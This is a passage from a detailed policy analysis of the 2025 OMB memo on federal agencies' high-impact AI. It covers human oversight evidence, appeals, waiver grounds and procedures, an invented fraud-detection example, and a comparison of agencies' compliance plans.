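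How often people follow wrong AI advice also varies between groups. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification and could then change it after seeing an AI recommendation. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0% in the general public and 3.9% at West Point, the US Army's academy. Military education might explain the gap, but the two groups differ in many other ways. The study also didn't measure how often people miss something because the AI fails to flag it, which could be the main danger with a tool like REACH VET.

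Some evidence is more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing debt cases in which a court may rule against someone who never responded to the lawsuit. The tool points reviewers to the relevant passages in the case documents. It raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, cut their time per requirement by over 25%, and reduced their errors about the balance owed by 62%. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to food assistance, cites a randomized trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions, as long as the chatbots were accurate.

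The default judgment tool let people check a specific claim against a document, but a hiring score or risk score gives them much less to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment that fits this pattern, in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

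None of these experiments observed federal officials deciding real cases, so the error rates may not apply to them. But the results suggest that an agency shouldn't treat human oversight as a substitute for the other practices. Human oversight is still worth keeping, because even a reviewer who catches only the obvious errors prevents some harm, and without oversight no one could stop a system that had clearly gone wrong.

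### Appeals and feedback

An agency must give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal negative impacts, "when appropriate". It can extend an existing appeals process, and it should avoid burdening those affected unnecessarily. Appeals catch errors in individual cases that testing and internal review missed. For instance, the affected person may know that the agency's records list the wrong income.

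*Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists disputes over algorithmic decisions about government benefits and how much access challengers had to evidence. Challengers had full access and won redress in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In Indiana, challengers to the state's automated welfare system had no access, and their challenge failed. Access isn't always necessary, since California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits without it. These disputes are prominent, so they are weak evidence about ordinary appeals, but they show that an agency's own checks can miss errors until outsiders challenge them. Without an appeal, a person would have to persuade the agency informally or go to court.

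The seventh practice, "Consult and Incorporate Feedback", requires less than its title suggests. Agencies must give users and the public an option to submit feedback, "where appropriate", and use it when making decisions about the AI. Feedback can reveal problems that designers didn't expect, such as a benefits chatbot that confuses people with limited English. But a feedback form would catch few of these problems if the people affected didn't know about the form or the AI. Waiving this practice would probably do less immediate harm than waiving appeals, because feedback doesn't reverse decisions. However, it can reveal a problem before hundreds of people have appealed.

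### How an agency can do less without a waiver

The practices on monitoring, human oversight, appeals and feedback contain qualifiers such as "where feasible" and "when appropriate". An agency that decides an appeal isn't appropriate for a system can argue that it has complied with the practice and so doesn't need a waiver. The memo also says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, which gives agencies another reason to do less.

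Some flexibility is sensible. Police can't ask a suspect for feedback on the software they're using to investigate that person, and a rule without exceptions would produce many pointless waivers. Young's memo had qualifiers too, including "where practicable" for appeals. But Young required agencies that couldn't offer an appeal to create an alternative form of human oversight, and Vought doesn't.

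The wording on fail-safes changed similarly. The 2024 wording required an agency to provide a fail-safe when immediate human intervention was not practicable. The 2025 wording requires one only when the fail-safe itself is practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices. An agency that can offer neither human intervention nor a fail-safe would have needed a waiver under the old wording, but may not need one now.

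### What changed from the 2024 memo

Testing, impact assessments, monitoring, training and human oversight all remain, but the 2024 memo was stricter on several points:

| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Should show that the AI will deliver its benefits and that the agency can sufficiently reduce its risks | No specific result required |
| Benefits and risks | Agencies should not use AI whose benefits don't meaningfully outweigh its risks | Agencies document benefits and impacts, and an official accepts the risk |
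| Independent review | By the chief AI officer, an oversight board or an office that already does testing | By someone in the agency who didn't help develop the AI |
| Human review after launch | At least once a year, with new tests | Periodically, where feasible |
| Discrimination | Look for significant disparities between groups, and reduce unlawful discrimination and harmful bias | Look for effects that may break civil rights laws, and apply "appropriate mitigations" |
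| Notice | Tell people when the use of AI leads to an adverse decision about them | Not required |
| Opt-out | Offer a human alternative where practicable, except in areas such as fraud detection | Not required, except in pilots where possible |
| Public input | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to submit feedback, where appropriate |

The changes don't all weaken the rules. Young's requirements on appeals and public input applied only to rights-impacting AI, while Vought's apply to all high-impact AI. The signed risk acceptance and the cost analysis are new. Anex-Ries, the digital rights analyst, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that a single category would probably be much easier for agencies to apply.

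Friedler and Selbst warn against reading too much into every cut, because the new memo is about a third shorter and some of the missing text was repetitive. But they think the narrower language on discrimination was deliberate. The words "equity" and "bias" are gone, and agencies now have to look only for discrimination that is already illegal. President Trump has also rejected "disparate impact", the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory if it disproportionately harms a protected group. An algorithm can do this without anyone intending it, so an agency that follows the president's view may find a large disparity and conclude that it doesn't need to fix it.

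### Cross-party support or a lower floor

Friedler, who contributed to the 2024 memo, and Selbst nevertheless consider the continuity more striking than the changes. In *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* (2025), they note that both administrations ban high-impact AI that lacks the minimum practices and largely agree on what those practices are. They argue that a government with thousands of AI uses needs a document like this, whichever party is in power. Brookings adds that, because of this continuity, the money agencies spent on AI experts and oversight under Biden wasn't wasted.

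Civil rights groups have focused more on the protections that were removed. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, welcomed the remaining safeguards but objected that removing notice of adverse decisions weakens transparency. Writing for the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, Wildgen argues in *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind* that the loss of protections could allow faulty and harmful AI. Langevin sees a shift from preventing discrimination to offering remedies afterward. The administration also presents the change as a loosening, crediting the new memo in its July 2025 AI plan with "reducing onerous rules" from the Biden years.

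Both views are right about part of the memo. Most of the surviving practices rely on agency staff to find problems, while notice, opt-outs and consultation gave a larger role to the people affected. Experiments suggest that reviewers miss many errors, especially plausible ones, so losing that outside check may do more harm than the similarity of the two memos implies.

Notice is probably the most serious loss, because appeals depend on it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) studied CalFresh, California's food assistance program, and observed that the notice a household receives is often the only public explanation of a decision. People who lose a federal benefit may still get a letter, but the 2025 memo doesn't require it to mention AI. Someone wrongly flagged by a fraud detection model could appeal without knowing that a model was involved.

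## How a waiver is granted, renewed and published

An agency that can't or doesn't want to apply one of the seven safeguards to a high-impact system may ask its chief AI officer to waive it. Sections 4(a)(ii) to (iv) of Vought's 2025 memo specify who decides and what must happen afterward, but give little guidance on how strong the reasons have to be.

### From risk assessment to decision

A waiver applies to "a specific covered AI application or component". A chief AI officer therefore can't waive the appeals requirement for a whole department or for every product from one vendor. The officer can waive a requirement for one part of a system, such as the chatbot in a larger benefits platform. The officer may waive "one or more" requirements, so the wording allows a waiver of all seven practices for the same system.

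The officer first needs a risk assessment specific to the system and its context. A general study of facial recognition wouldn't support a waiver for the cameras at a particular border crossing. Vought doesn't say who writes the assessment, what evidence it needs or how it differs from the impact assessment. An agency must therefore assess the risk in some form even if it wants to skip the impact assessment. Skipping testing is a harder problem, because the agency has to judge the system's risks without the results that would best reveal them.

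The officer then finds in writing that at least one of two grounds applies. The memo calls this finding a "determination" too, but the system stays in the high-impact category.

The officer must act "in coordination with other relevant officials". Vought doesn't name these officials or require them to agree. At large agencies the AI governance board includes lawyers and people responsible for privacy and civil rights, but the officer doesn't have to bring a waiver to the board. An officer who consulted the civil rights office and then overrode its objection would probably meet the requirement.

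The chief AI officer may not delegate the decision "down to other officials", so a program manager cannot waive the safeguards on their own system. But an agency can give that title to its chief information officer, who may be responsible for the system.

### Reporting, tracking and renewal

The officer has 30 days after granting a waiver to report its scope, justification and supporting evidence to OMB. The same deadline applies to reporting a revocation. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* confirms both deadlines, although the table at the end of the memo conflicts with them.

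The officer must also keep a central record of the agency's waivers and reassess a waiver after "significant changes to the conditions or context in which the AI is used". Moving a tool from one clinic to a national program would surely count. It is less clear whether a vendor's update to the model would, because it changes the AI but not necessarily the conditions in which it is used. In the memo, Vought defines a "significant modification" to include updates to the AI, but the reassessment rule doesn't use that term. An agency that read the rule literally could keep a waiver based on a risk assessment of an older model.

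Once a year, the officer must certify that each waiver is still valid. The memo doesn't require a new risk assessment for this, so the officer could gather new evidence or simply sign a list. It also doesn't say what happens if the officer misses the deadline. Under the previous rules, OMB told chief AI officers to recertify their active waivers by 1 December 2024 and report the full list. OMB's 2025 instructions don't ask for a similar list.

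The officer can revoke a waiver at any time. The agency must then meet the requirement or stop using the AI, and the memo sets no grace period. An officer who expects a shutdown to be disruptive may therefore hesitate to revoke a waiver even after its justification has weakened.

### What agencies must publish

Each agency must publish a summary of every waiver and its justification, "to the extent consistent with law and governmentwide policy". An agency with no active waivers or determinations must say so publicly. Under the 2024 memo, for example, the Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD 2024* reported that the department had no waivers and would not issue any "at present". The department is exempt from listing its individual AI uses, but it must still publish waivers.

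OMB set 3 April 2026 as the date for publishing the summaries. Neither the memo nor the 2025 reporting guidance sets a deadline for publishing waivers granted after that. The guidance calls for a summary of each "active" waiver, so an agency that updated its page once a year could grant a waiver, use it for several months and revoke it without the public ever seeing it.

An agency that withholds AI uses from its public inventory must still publish how many of them have at least one waived requirement, and how many requirements it waived for each. An agency can withhold a use for reasons the Freedom of Information Act recognizes, such as protecting an investigation, but not to avoid embarrassment.

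The summary doesn't have to include the risk assessment, the evidence sent to OMB or an estimate of how many people the waiver affects. The agency's internal impact assessment should refer to any relevant waivers, so the official who signs to accept the remaining risk will probably know about them.

### The two grounds

The first ground for a waiver is that meeting the requirement "would increase risks to safety or rights overall". Suppose Veterans Affairs had an improved version of REACH VET ready, but full testing would take six months. If the current model were missing veterans at risk, some could die during the wait. The department might reasonably launch the new version after a shorter check and complete the tests while it ran.

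The word "overall" is hard to apply because Vought doesn't say what the officer should compare. In the REACH VET example, launching early could be safer than keeping the old model but riskier than having clinicians review more patients themselves for six months. An agency that makes only the first comparison can more easily justify a waiver. The word also lets the officer weigh one group's risks against another's. A faster screening tool might protect most travelers but cause a few to be wrongly detained, and Vought doesn't say how much weight those few should get.

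The second ground is that meeting the requirement "would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". For example, a food safety agency might use AI to choose which imported shipments to inspect. If it had not finished its impact assessment by the April 2026 deadline and no longer had the staff to choose shipments by hand, switching off the AI might leave dangerous food uninspected. Waiving the assessment for a few months could be sensible.

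The memo doesn't define most of the important words in this ground either. "Critical" could mean operations that protect life and health, or anything central to the agency's mission. The memo also doesn't specify who has to find the impediment "unacceptable", or require the officer to look first for a less disruptive way to comply. In the food safety case, the officer wouldn't have to ask whether the agency could borrow inspectors from another office.

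Still, the wording excludes some requests. The officer has to find that the requirement *would* cause the problem, not just that it might. An impediment has to be unacceptable and has to affect a critical operation. A manager who wanted a waiver for an optional tool that sorts suggestions from the public, and argued only that testing was expensive, would have a weak case on either ground.

### The same test as in 2024

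This test first appeared in OMB's *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023). Young kept it in the final 2024 memo, and Vought kept it in the 2025 memo. Both memos use identical wording in the sentence that sets out the two grounds, from "in coordination with other relevant officials" to "critical agency operations".

The procedure around the test has changed more:

| | November 2023 draft | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
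|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Specific to the system | Specific to the system and its context | Same as 2024 |
| One waiver for a group of similar systems | Allowed | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Duration | As long as the agency uses the AI | No end date, but the agency certifies it annually | No end date, but the chief AI officer certifies it annually |
| Delegation | Not barred | Barred | Barred |
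| Report to OMB | Within 30 days of granting | Within 30 days of granting or revoking | Same as 2024 |
| Public summary | Not required | Required | Required |
| Extra time to comply | OMB can grant a limited extension | OMB can grant one extension of up to a year | No extensions |

The waiver rules improved most between the draft and the 2024 memo. Some members of the public told OMB that chief AI officers would have too much discretion, and proposed publishing waiver requests, reviewing waivers periodically, setting time limits or abolishing waivers. OMB said it had added annual certification and public summaries in response, but it did not add a time limit.

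Vought kept these additions. The 2025 memo looks slightly stricter on one point, because it omits Young's footnote allowing a single waiver for a group of closely related systems with substantially identical risks. But Vought also tells agencies to "streamline approvals" for closely related uses, which an officer might cite to justify handling several waivers together.

Young also set a separate, easier test for waiving one safeguard, the right to opt out of AI in favor of a human. A chief AI officer could waive it if a human alternative would be less fair, or if offering one would cause the agency "undue hardship". That test disappeared along with the opt-out requirement.

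Langevin nevertheless describes the 2025 test as "a broader, more permissive standard than under Biden", which is wrong as a description of the wording. Langevin's paraphrase also makes the test sound looser than it is, because it refers to compliance that "might" impede "agency objectives". The memo requires that compliance would impede critical operations, and an agency can have many objectives that aren't critical operations.

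Langevin also argues, more plausibly, that the tone and purpose of waivers have shifted. Vought asks agencies to "lessen the burden of bureaucratic restrictions" and to build processes for "the timely deployment of AI". Young made chief AI officers responsible for setting up controls to ensure that their agencies didn't use non-compliant AI. Vought still makes them responsible for overseeing compliance, but lists promoting adoption first. These priorities may well influence an officer deciding whether a delay is "unacceptable".

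If so, the same wording could produce more waivers under the new memo, though that is a prediction about how officers will behave. Waivers could also become less common, because agencies no longer have to notify people of adverse AI decisions or, except in pilots, offer an opt-out, so they don't need waivers from those duties. A fall in the number of waivers could therefore reflect weaker rules rather than better compliance.

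### The end of extensions

Before 2025, agencies could also ask OMB for more time. OMB memorandum M-24-10 allowed an extension of up to one year for a particular use of AI that couldn't feasibly meet the requirements by 1 December 2024. Agencies had to apply by mid-October, and OMB would not renew an extension.

An extension was in some ways harder to get than a waiver. The agency had to explain why it couldn't comply, describe how it was limiting the risks in the meantime and provide a plan to meet every requirement. Of these, a waiver required only the justification. OMB could refuse an extension, but the chief AI officer could grant a waiver without OMB's permission.

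Vought's memo does not allow extensions. This did not give agencies less time at first, because its April 2026 deadline fell four months after the last possible extension would have expired. After that deadline, some requests that would once have gone to OMB as extensions may go to the chief AI officer as waivers.

### Whether delay alone could qualify

The memo doesn't say whether a delay can be an "unacceptable impediment". In ordinary English it can, and Vought's emphasis on speed gives that reading some support. But there are good reasons to think delay alone should not qualify.

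Every safeguard takes time, so if any delay counted as an impediment, an agency could waive any safeguard. The ground also refers to "operations". When an agency postpones a new tool, its existing operations usually continue, though perhaps slowly and expensively. The agency loses an improvement, but the delay doesn't impede the work it already does.

The history of the wording supports the same conclusion. Young provided extensions for agencies that needed time and an "undue hardship" test for opt-outs, which would have been odd if the general waiver already covered delay and hardship. Vought removed both but left the general test unchanged, and nothing in his memo suggests that he meant it to replace them.

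Delay could still justify a waiver because of the harm it would cause. After a hurricane, an agency might receive ten times its usual number of aid applications and need AI to sort them within days. If it had to spend two months on an impact assessment first, families could go without shelter, and the operation would arguably have failed. The agency would then base the waiver on the harm to those families, which it would have to show in the risk assessment. Missing a manager's end-of-quarter launch date would cause no comparable harm.

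A waiver is also easier to justify for a system already in use than for a new one, because switching off the existing system can interrupt work that depends on it. An agency could therefore deploy a system before the safeguards are ready and later argue that it has become indispensable. The memo doesn't prevent the officer from accepting that argument, even though the agency would have created the dependence.

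### Whether a waiver could reach beyond the seven practices

The officer may waive "requirements in this section". In the 2024 memo, this phrase was in the section that contained the minimum practices, so its meaning was fairly clear. Vought moved the clause to section 4(a), "Determining High-Impact AI", while the practices are in section 4(b). "This section" probably means all of section 4, because if it meant only 4(a), the officer couldn't waive any of the practices and the clause would be pointless.

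But besides the seven practices, section 4 requires agencies to stop using non-compliant AI, keep pilots limited, and report and publish waivers. Read literally, the waiver clause might let an officer waive the duty to publish a waiver, or the limit on how long a pilot can run.

That reading is probably wrong. The clause's heading is "Authorizing Waivers from Minimum Practices for High-Impact AI", and the next paragraph's heading also refers to waivers from minimum practices. OMB's 2025 reporting guidance likewise describes the power more narrowly, as one to waive "minimum risk management practices in Section 4(b)".

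An officer can probably waive part of a practice, because the clause refers to "requirements" and each practice contains several. An officer could, for example, waive the independent review in the impact assessment and leave the rest in place. A narrow waiver like this is better for the public than a broad one, but the memo doesn't tell officers to choose the narrowest waiver that would solve the problem.

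### What the memo does not require

Several checks that a reader might expect are missing from the waiver rules:

- OMB does not have to approve a waiver, and may not hear of it until 30 days after it takes effect.
- Nobody independent has to review the risk assessment, inside or outside the agency.
- The agency does not have to replace the missing safeguard with another one.
- A waiver has no fixed end date.
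- The agency does not have to tell the people affected.

Surprisingly, an agency may not need an independent review to waive a safeguard, even though an ordinary impact assessment requires one.

The lack of substitute safeguards may do the most harm. An agency that can't test a system before launch could introduce it in one office first, or have staff double-check a sample of its outputs. A careful officer would insist on a substitute of this kind. The impact assessment should describe measures to reduce expected harms, which may lead the agency to consider alternatives, but the officer can grant the waiver without requiring them.

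There are reasons to leave out some of these checks. OMB may not have enough staff to judge hundreds of technical requests, and in an emergency its approval could come too late. A fixed end date could force an agency to reapply for a waiver even when the reason for it is permanent, as with a safety device that must act faster than a person can. These reasons apply less well to substitute safeguards, which the agency could choose without waiting for anyone.

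A waiver lifts only the memo's requirements, and Vought states that agencies must still comply with applicable law. Commenters on the 2023 draft worried that an agency could use a waiver to avoid notifying people even when another law required it. OMB replied that its safeguards supplement existing legal duties and don't replace them. A chief AI officer therefore can't waive a notice or hearing that the Constitution or a benefits statute requires.

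### An invented example: a fraud detector

This example and its numbers are invented. An agency uses AI to screen 200,000 benefit claims a month for fraud. The system flags 4,000 of them (2%), and 1,600 of those (40%) are legitimate. The agency stops payment on a flagged claim unless an investigator checks and clears it first.

Fraud detection is presumed to be high-impact, and a flag that can stop a payment is probably a principal basis for an action. Suppose that investigators clear half of the wrong flags and never clear a fraudulent claim. Suppose also that when the agency wrongly stops payments, a quarter of the people affected appeal, and they all win.

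With the safeguards in place, investigators clear 800 of the 1,600 legitimate claims, and the agency wrongly stops the other 800 payments. Of the 800 people affected, 200 appeal and get their money. The other 600 lose it, perhaps because they don't understand the letter or assume the agency must be right.

#### A request to waive human review

Checking a claim takes half an hour, so the investigators spend 2,000 hours a month on flags, roughly the work of a dozen full-time staff. The program's manager asks the chief AI officer to waive human review so that the system can stop payments by itself. The manager argues that the agency needs those staff for a critical operation, processing new claims.

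The manager could also use the first ground by arguing that removing the review reduces the overall risk, because a long queue harms legitimate claimants if the agency holds every flagged payment until an investigator is free. But the agency would still stop those payments without the review. It could avoid this harm by continuing to pay until someone has checked the claim, or reduce the workload by flagging only the most suspicious claims. A good risk assessment would consider both options, but the memo doesn't explicitly require it to.

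If the officer grants the waiver, the agency wrongly stops 1,600 payments a month instead of 800. An investigator would have cleared the additional 800 claimants a month, or 9,600 a year. Some may miss a rent payment while they appeal. The agency also has to handle 400 successful appeals a month instead of 200, which uses up some of the time it saved.

Because the agency tested the system, the officer would know that 40% of the flags are wrong and could estimate this harm in advance, but wouldn't know which claimants were legitimate.

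The agency might publish a summary saying that it waived human review because checking every flag would delay processing new claims. That summary could satisfy the memo without mentioning the 1,600 people. The inventory wouldn't add much, since its questions cover fail-safes and appeals but not whether a person checks each decision. A claimant would receive whatever notice benefits law requires, which might not mention the AI or the waiver.

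#### A request to waive testing

Suppose instead that the system is new and the agency keeps human review. Testing would take four months, and the manager wants to launch before the busiest part of the year. The vendor says only 10% of flags are wrong. The officer accepts this figure and waives testing.

The agency wrongly stops 800 payments a month, the same number as with every safeguard in place, but it doesn't know the real error rate. Investigators and appeals together reveal 1,000 wrong flags a month, or 25% of the total. That should make the agency doubt the vendor, but it is still well below 40%. The agency wrongly stops 3,200 payments during the four months it saved.

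A test before launch could have revealed the problem while the agency could still fix the system, raise the threshold for flagging a claim or reject the product. It could also have shown whether the errors fell mostly on one group, such as people with several part-time jobs, and how much fraud the system missed among the 196,000 claims it didn't flag. The agency might still find some of this later, because it would have to monitor the system after launch.

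The officer could also waive both safeguards. The table compares the results:

| Per month | Both safeguards | Human review waived | Testing waived | Both waived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate claims flagged | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Cleared before payment stops | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Payments wrongly stopped | 800 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| People who never appeal | 600 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,200 |
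| Error rate the agency can see | 40% | 40% | 25% | 10% |

The first and third columns show the same harm only because the example assumes the agency launches the system unchanged after testing. In reality, the main benefit of a test is that the agency can act on the result.

When the officer waives both, the agency learns about errors mainly from appeals. These reveal 400 wrong flags out of 4,000, or 10%, which is the rate the vendor promised. The agency could conclude that the system works as promised while it wrongly stops 1,600 payments a month. The officer might then certify the waiver for another year in good faith.

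The public would probably learn that the agency had skipped testing, because the inventory includes a direct question about it. But the summary couldn't include a reliable error rate, since the agency wouldn't have one. The agency might also withhold the entry, arguing that publishing it would help people evade the fraud checks. If the law allowed that, the agency would only have to publish that it had one withheld AI use with two waived requirements.

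## How agencies have written their own waiver rules

In the 2025 memo, Vought specified who may grant a waiver and on what grounds, but left the procedure to each agency. Agencies described their procedures in their autumn 2025 compliance plans. OMB (2025) issued a template for the plans on 16 September, two weeks before they were due. In it, OMB asked agencies to describe any criteria of their own for waiving a minimum practice, and to explain how they would issue, deny, revoke, certify and track waivers. The short notice may partly explain why many of the answers are brief.

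Agencies' plans for waivers vary widely. The General Services Administration's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) described a board review, while the Office of Personnel Management's *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) gave the waiver decision to a board. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA, 2025) said waivers were for "exceptional circumstances", and the Department of Labor (2025) did not expect to need any.

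The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had not yet written a waiver procedure, according to its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency (CSOSA), which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, had yet to write most of its procedure. Homeland Security's procedure, which Langevin summarizes, closely follows OMB's waiver clause.

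| Agency | Who reviews and decides | Evidence required | How long a waiver lasts | Waivers expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA | The chief AI officer and a governance board, who must both approve | Written justification and a risk assessment of the specific system | No end date, reassessed annually | None issued by September 2025 |
| OPM | A governance board | Justification, risk assessment with proposed mitigations, and a timeline for compliance "if applicable" | No fixed end date, "periodic review" | Not stated |
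| National Archives | The chief AI officer alone | Written determination | No end date, certified annually | Not stated, but no high-impact uses |
| Labor | The chief AI officer's office | Whatever OMB's criteria require | Not stated | None |
| HHS | The acting chief AI officer, with officials who oversee the system | Not yet written | Not yet written | Not stated |
| CSOSA | The chief AI officer | Not yet written | Not yet written | None needed |
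| Homeland Security | The chief AI officer, with other relevant officials | Written risk assessment of the system and its context | Re-evaluated annually | Not disclosed, according to Langevin |

Only OPM specified who asks for a waiver (the program office that can't meet the safeguard). GSA requires a formal request but doesn't name the applicant. Langevin lists GSA's existing waivers as "undisclosed", but GSA said in its plan that it had not issued any.

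### Who decides

At GSA, a waiver request goes to the chief AI officer and the Evidence-Based Data Governance Executive (EDGE) Board. The deputy administrator chairs the board, and the chief AI officer co-chairs it. Its members are about twenty senior officials, including the general counsel, the chief privacy officer and the head of the civil rights office. OMB's clause allows a chief AI officer to overrule the civil rights office, but at GSA the officer would have to persuade a board that includes the head of that office.

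GSA's waiver requests already went to the board under an earlier plan, archived in January 2025, so this check predates the 2025 memo.

The check may have weakened in November 2025, when GSA told its chief AI officer in a directive to issue waivers "when appropriate" and "in coordination with relevant officials". The directive doesn't list approving waivers among the board's duties. It is GSA's internal rule, whereas the compliance plan only describes GSA's procedures to OMB and the public. The board still makes the final ruling on high-impact uses, so it would probably see a waiver that came with a new system, but it might not see a later waiver for a system it had already approved. In October 2026, GSA's *SI governance* (2026) still described the body, by then renamed the SI Governance Board, as "decisional".

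OPM gives its board even more power, letting it approve, deny or conditionally approve a waiver. OPM's director chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. This fits poorly with the 2025 memo, under which only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver. OPM could comply by having the officer make the written determination after the board agrees. But if the board approved a waiver that the officer opposed, the waiver would probably be invalid under OMB's rules.

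The National Archives gives its chief AI officer "sole, non-delegable authority" over waiver decisions. This is closer to the memo, but a waiver could get little scrutiny from anyone else if the officer does little to follow OMB's instruction to coordinate with other officials.

At HHS, the acting chief AI officer will coordinate with "appropriate officials overseeing these high-impact uses". Those officials know the systems best, but they may also be the most eager to keep them running. HHS has a governance board for "all major decisions related to AI", but HHS doesn't specify whether a waiver counts as one, and the board has to meet only twice a year.

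Labor has no board review for waivers either, though its ordinary process could catch a weak request. Each quarter, staff from the department's civil rights, privacy, disability and legal offices, among others, meet to review impact assessments. If a bureau and the chief AI officer's office can't agree on an assessment, the bureau can't go ahead with the AI. When the chief AI officer's office has helped develop a system, an outside auditor checks that the system complies with the safeguards. This deals with the office's conflict of interest, but the auditor doesn't review decisions to waive the safeguards.

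### What an agency has to show

None of these agencies published a detailed test of its own. GSA reported that it had no distinct criteria. Labor planned to follow OMB's criteria and to amend its plan if it needed more. But some agencies restated OMB's test in ways that changed it.

The National Archives sounds the strictest. It promised to approach waivers with "the utmost scrutiny", and it attributed the "exceptional circumstances" condition to the 2025 memo, but the memo doesn't contain that phrase. *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (National Law Review, 2025), a law firm's summary for government contractors, treated the condition as a real limit on the chief AI officer.

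The test that follows is looser than OMB's, though. The officer must find that a safeguard would "increase risk or impede critical operations", while OMB requires that it increase risks *overall* or create an *unacceptable* impediment. Without those two words, almost any delay to a critical operation would justify a waiver. OMB's wording still binds the National Archives, so the difference would matter mainly if officials followed their own plan without checking the memo.

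OPM didn't repeat either of OMB's grounds for a waiver. Its program offices can ask for one when they "cannot meet" a safeguard, and can cite "technical or operational constraints". A team that hadn't finished its testing could plausibly request a waiver on these terms.

However, OPM asks for more useful evidence than OMB does. The program office must propose ways to reduce the risk and, where applicable, give a date by which it will comply fully, neither of which the 2025 memo requires. These additions make an OPM waiver closely resemble the extensions that OMB abolished in 2025, except that OPM's own board grants it.

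GSA repeated both of OMB's grounds for a waiver almost word for word, and its chief AI officer can attach conditions to a waiver. GSA's plan also kept several safeguards that OMB had dropped. For AI it calls "higher-impact", staff must look for disparate impacts on protected groups, notify people who are negatively affected and, where practicable, let them opt out. The chief AI officer can waive "one or more stated requirements", which seems to include these safeguards. Such a waiver would probably not have to go to OMB, because OMB no longer requires them.

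None of the agencies set a maximum duration for waivers. According to the law firm's summary of its plan, the Federal Reserve will report to OMB within 30 days of annual certifications and significant modifications. This schedule seems to follow the table at the end of the 2025 memo rather than the main text. If the Federal Reserve took the table literally, OMB might not hear about a new waiver until the first annual certification.

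### Procedures still to be written

HHS published its plan on 30 September 2025 and expected to work on a waiver procedure "throughout FY26". That work could have continued until the end of September 2026, almost six months after the April deadline for agencies to have the safeguards in place. HHS also promised that its divisions would stop using any AI that missed the deadline. A division might have needed a waiver to keep using an AI system before HHS had decided how to handle waivers.

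The acting chief AI officer could still have granted a waiver under OMB's clause. But setting a neutral standard of evidence is harder when a request is already pending and refusing it means switching off a system that people use.

In its compliance plan, CSOSA first said it would set up a waiver procedure after approving an AI policy. But under a later question, it said it had already "outlined a straightforward process", in which the chief AI officer sets the criteria and grants waivers "only when necessary and justified". The policy it then issued, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), took effect in December and contains no waiver procedure. CSOSA had planned to put the details in a separate operational instruction, so it may have an internal procedure.

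The policy has other gaps. It refers readers to the compliance plan for a list of the members of CSOSA's AI governance board, but the plan has no such list, because small agencies don't have to report on their boards. The policy also describes high-impact AI as having the potential to affect society, the economy or individuals "at scale", a condition that OMB's definition doesn't include. An agency that supervises people in a single city could read those words as excluding most of its AI, and so not needing waivers for it.

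Labor wrote little about waivers because it didn't expect to need any. If that changed, the chief AI officer's office would "document that decision and direct the agency accordingly". Labor also refers to the safeguards as OMB's "recommended practices", although they are mandatory for high-impact AI. This may be loose drafting, but a bureau that took "recommended" literally might not realize it needed a waiver to skip a safeguard.

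Agencies with little or no high-impact AI understandably wrote little about waivers. The National Archives had no high-impact uses, and CSOSA had no AI that dealt directly with the public. Most agencies' inventories don't mention waivers, according to FedScoop, so few of these procedures have been tested in practice.

### Whether money and staff explain the differences

Langevin argues that agencies' procedures differ because of their capacity more than their missions. Langevin compared four agencies and found that Homeland Security and Labor had governance bodies and formal reviews, while the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency (CSOSA) was still setting up the basics. CSOSA's work relates to some of the most contested uses of algorithms, such as assessing the risk that people in the justice system pose. The people it supervises could have weaker protection than people who deal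 with a better-funded department, even if the AI were equally risky.

Langevin still thinks agencies should have some freedom. A tool that helps doctors choose a treatment can fail differently from one that screens benefit claims, so each agency needs to assess risks in its own setting. Langevin objects to differences in procedure, such as who reviews a request and what evidence they see, because the agencies' different missions don't justify them.

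Some procedural differences may be justified too. The National Archives has no high-impact uses, so it would gain little from a twenty-member board. A small agency can gather the relevant people quickly without one. If agencies try different approaches, they can also copy each other's good ideas, such as OPM's timeline for compliance.

Staffing has become a serious constraint. The Biden administration hired at least 200 experts in an "AI Talent Surge", but many were still on probation, and so easier to dismiss, when the job cuts began. About 317,000 federal workers left the government in 2025, according to Langevin. The cuts also hit whole digital teams, including GSA's 18F and Homeland Security's AI Corps. A newer program, TechForce, hires early-career technologists for two years, which gives them little time to learn an agency's systems and follow a waiver through its annual reviews.

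Agencies were failing to follow their AI rules before the cuts. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by the main federal AI policies. Nearly half of agencies had not published an inventory even though they were demonstrably using machine learning.

The compliance plans only partly fit Langevin's explanation. HHS, one of the largest departments, had no waiver procedure, while the much smaller OPM asked for the most evidence. The number of high-impact systems an agency expects to run may matter as much as its budget. Capacity probably matters more once a request arrives, because someone has to judge whether the risk assessment is sound.

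Capable agencies can also write loose waiver rules. Homeland Security, one of Langevin's examples of a capable agency, has since given its chief AI officer a much broader waiver power than OMB's.

### Homeland Security's power to waive its own prohibitions

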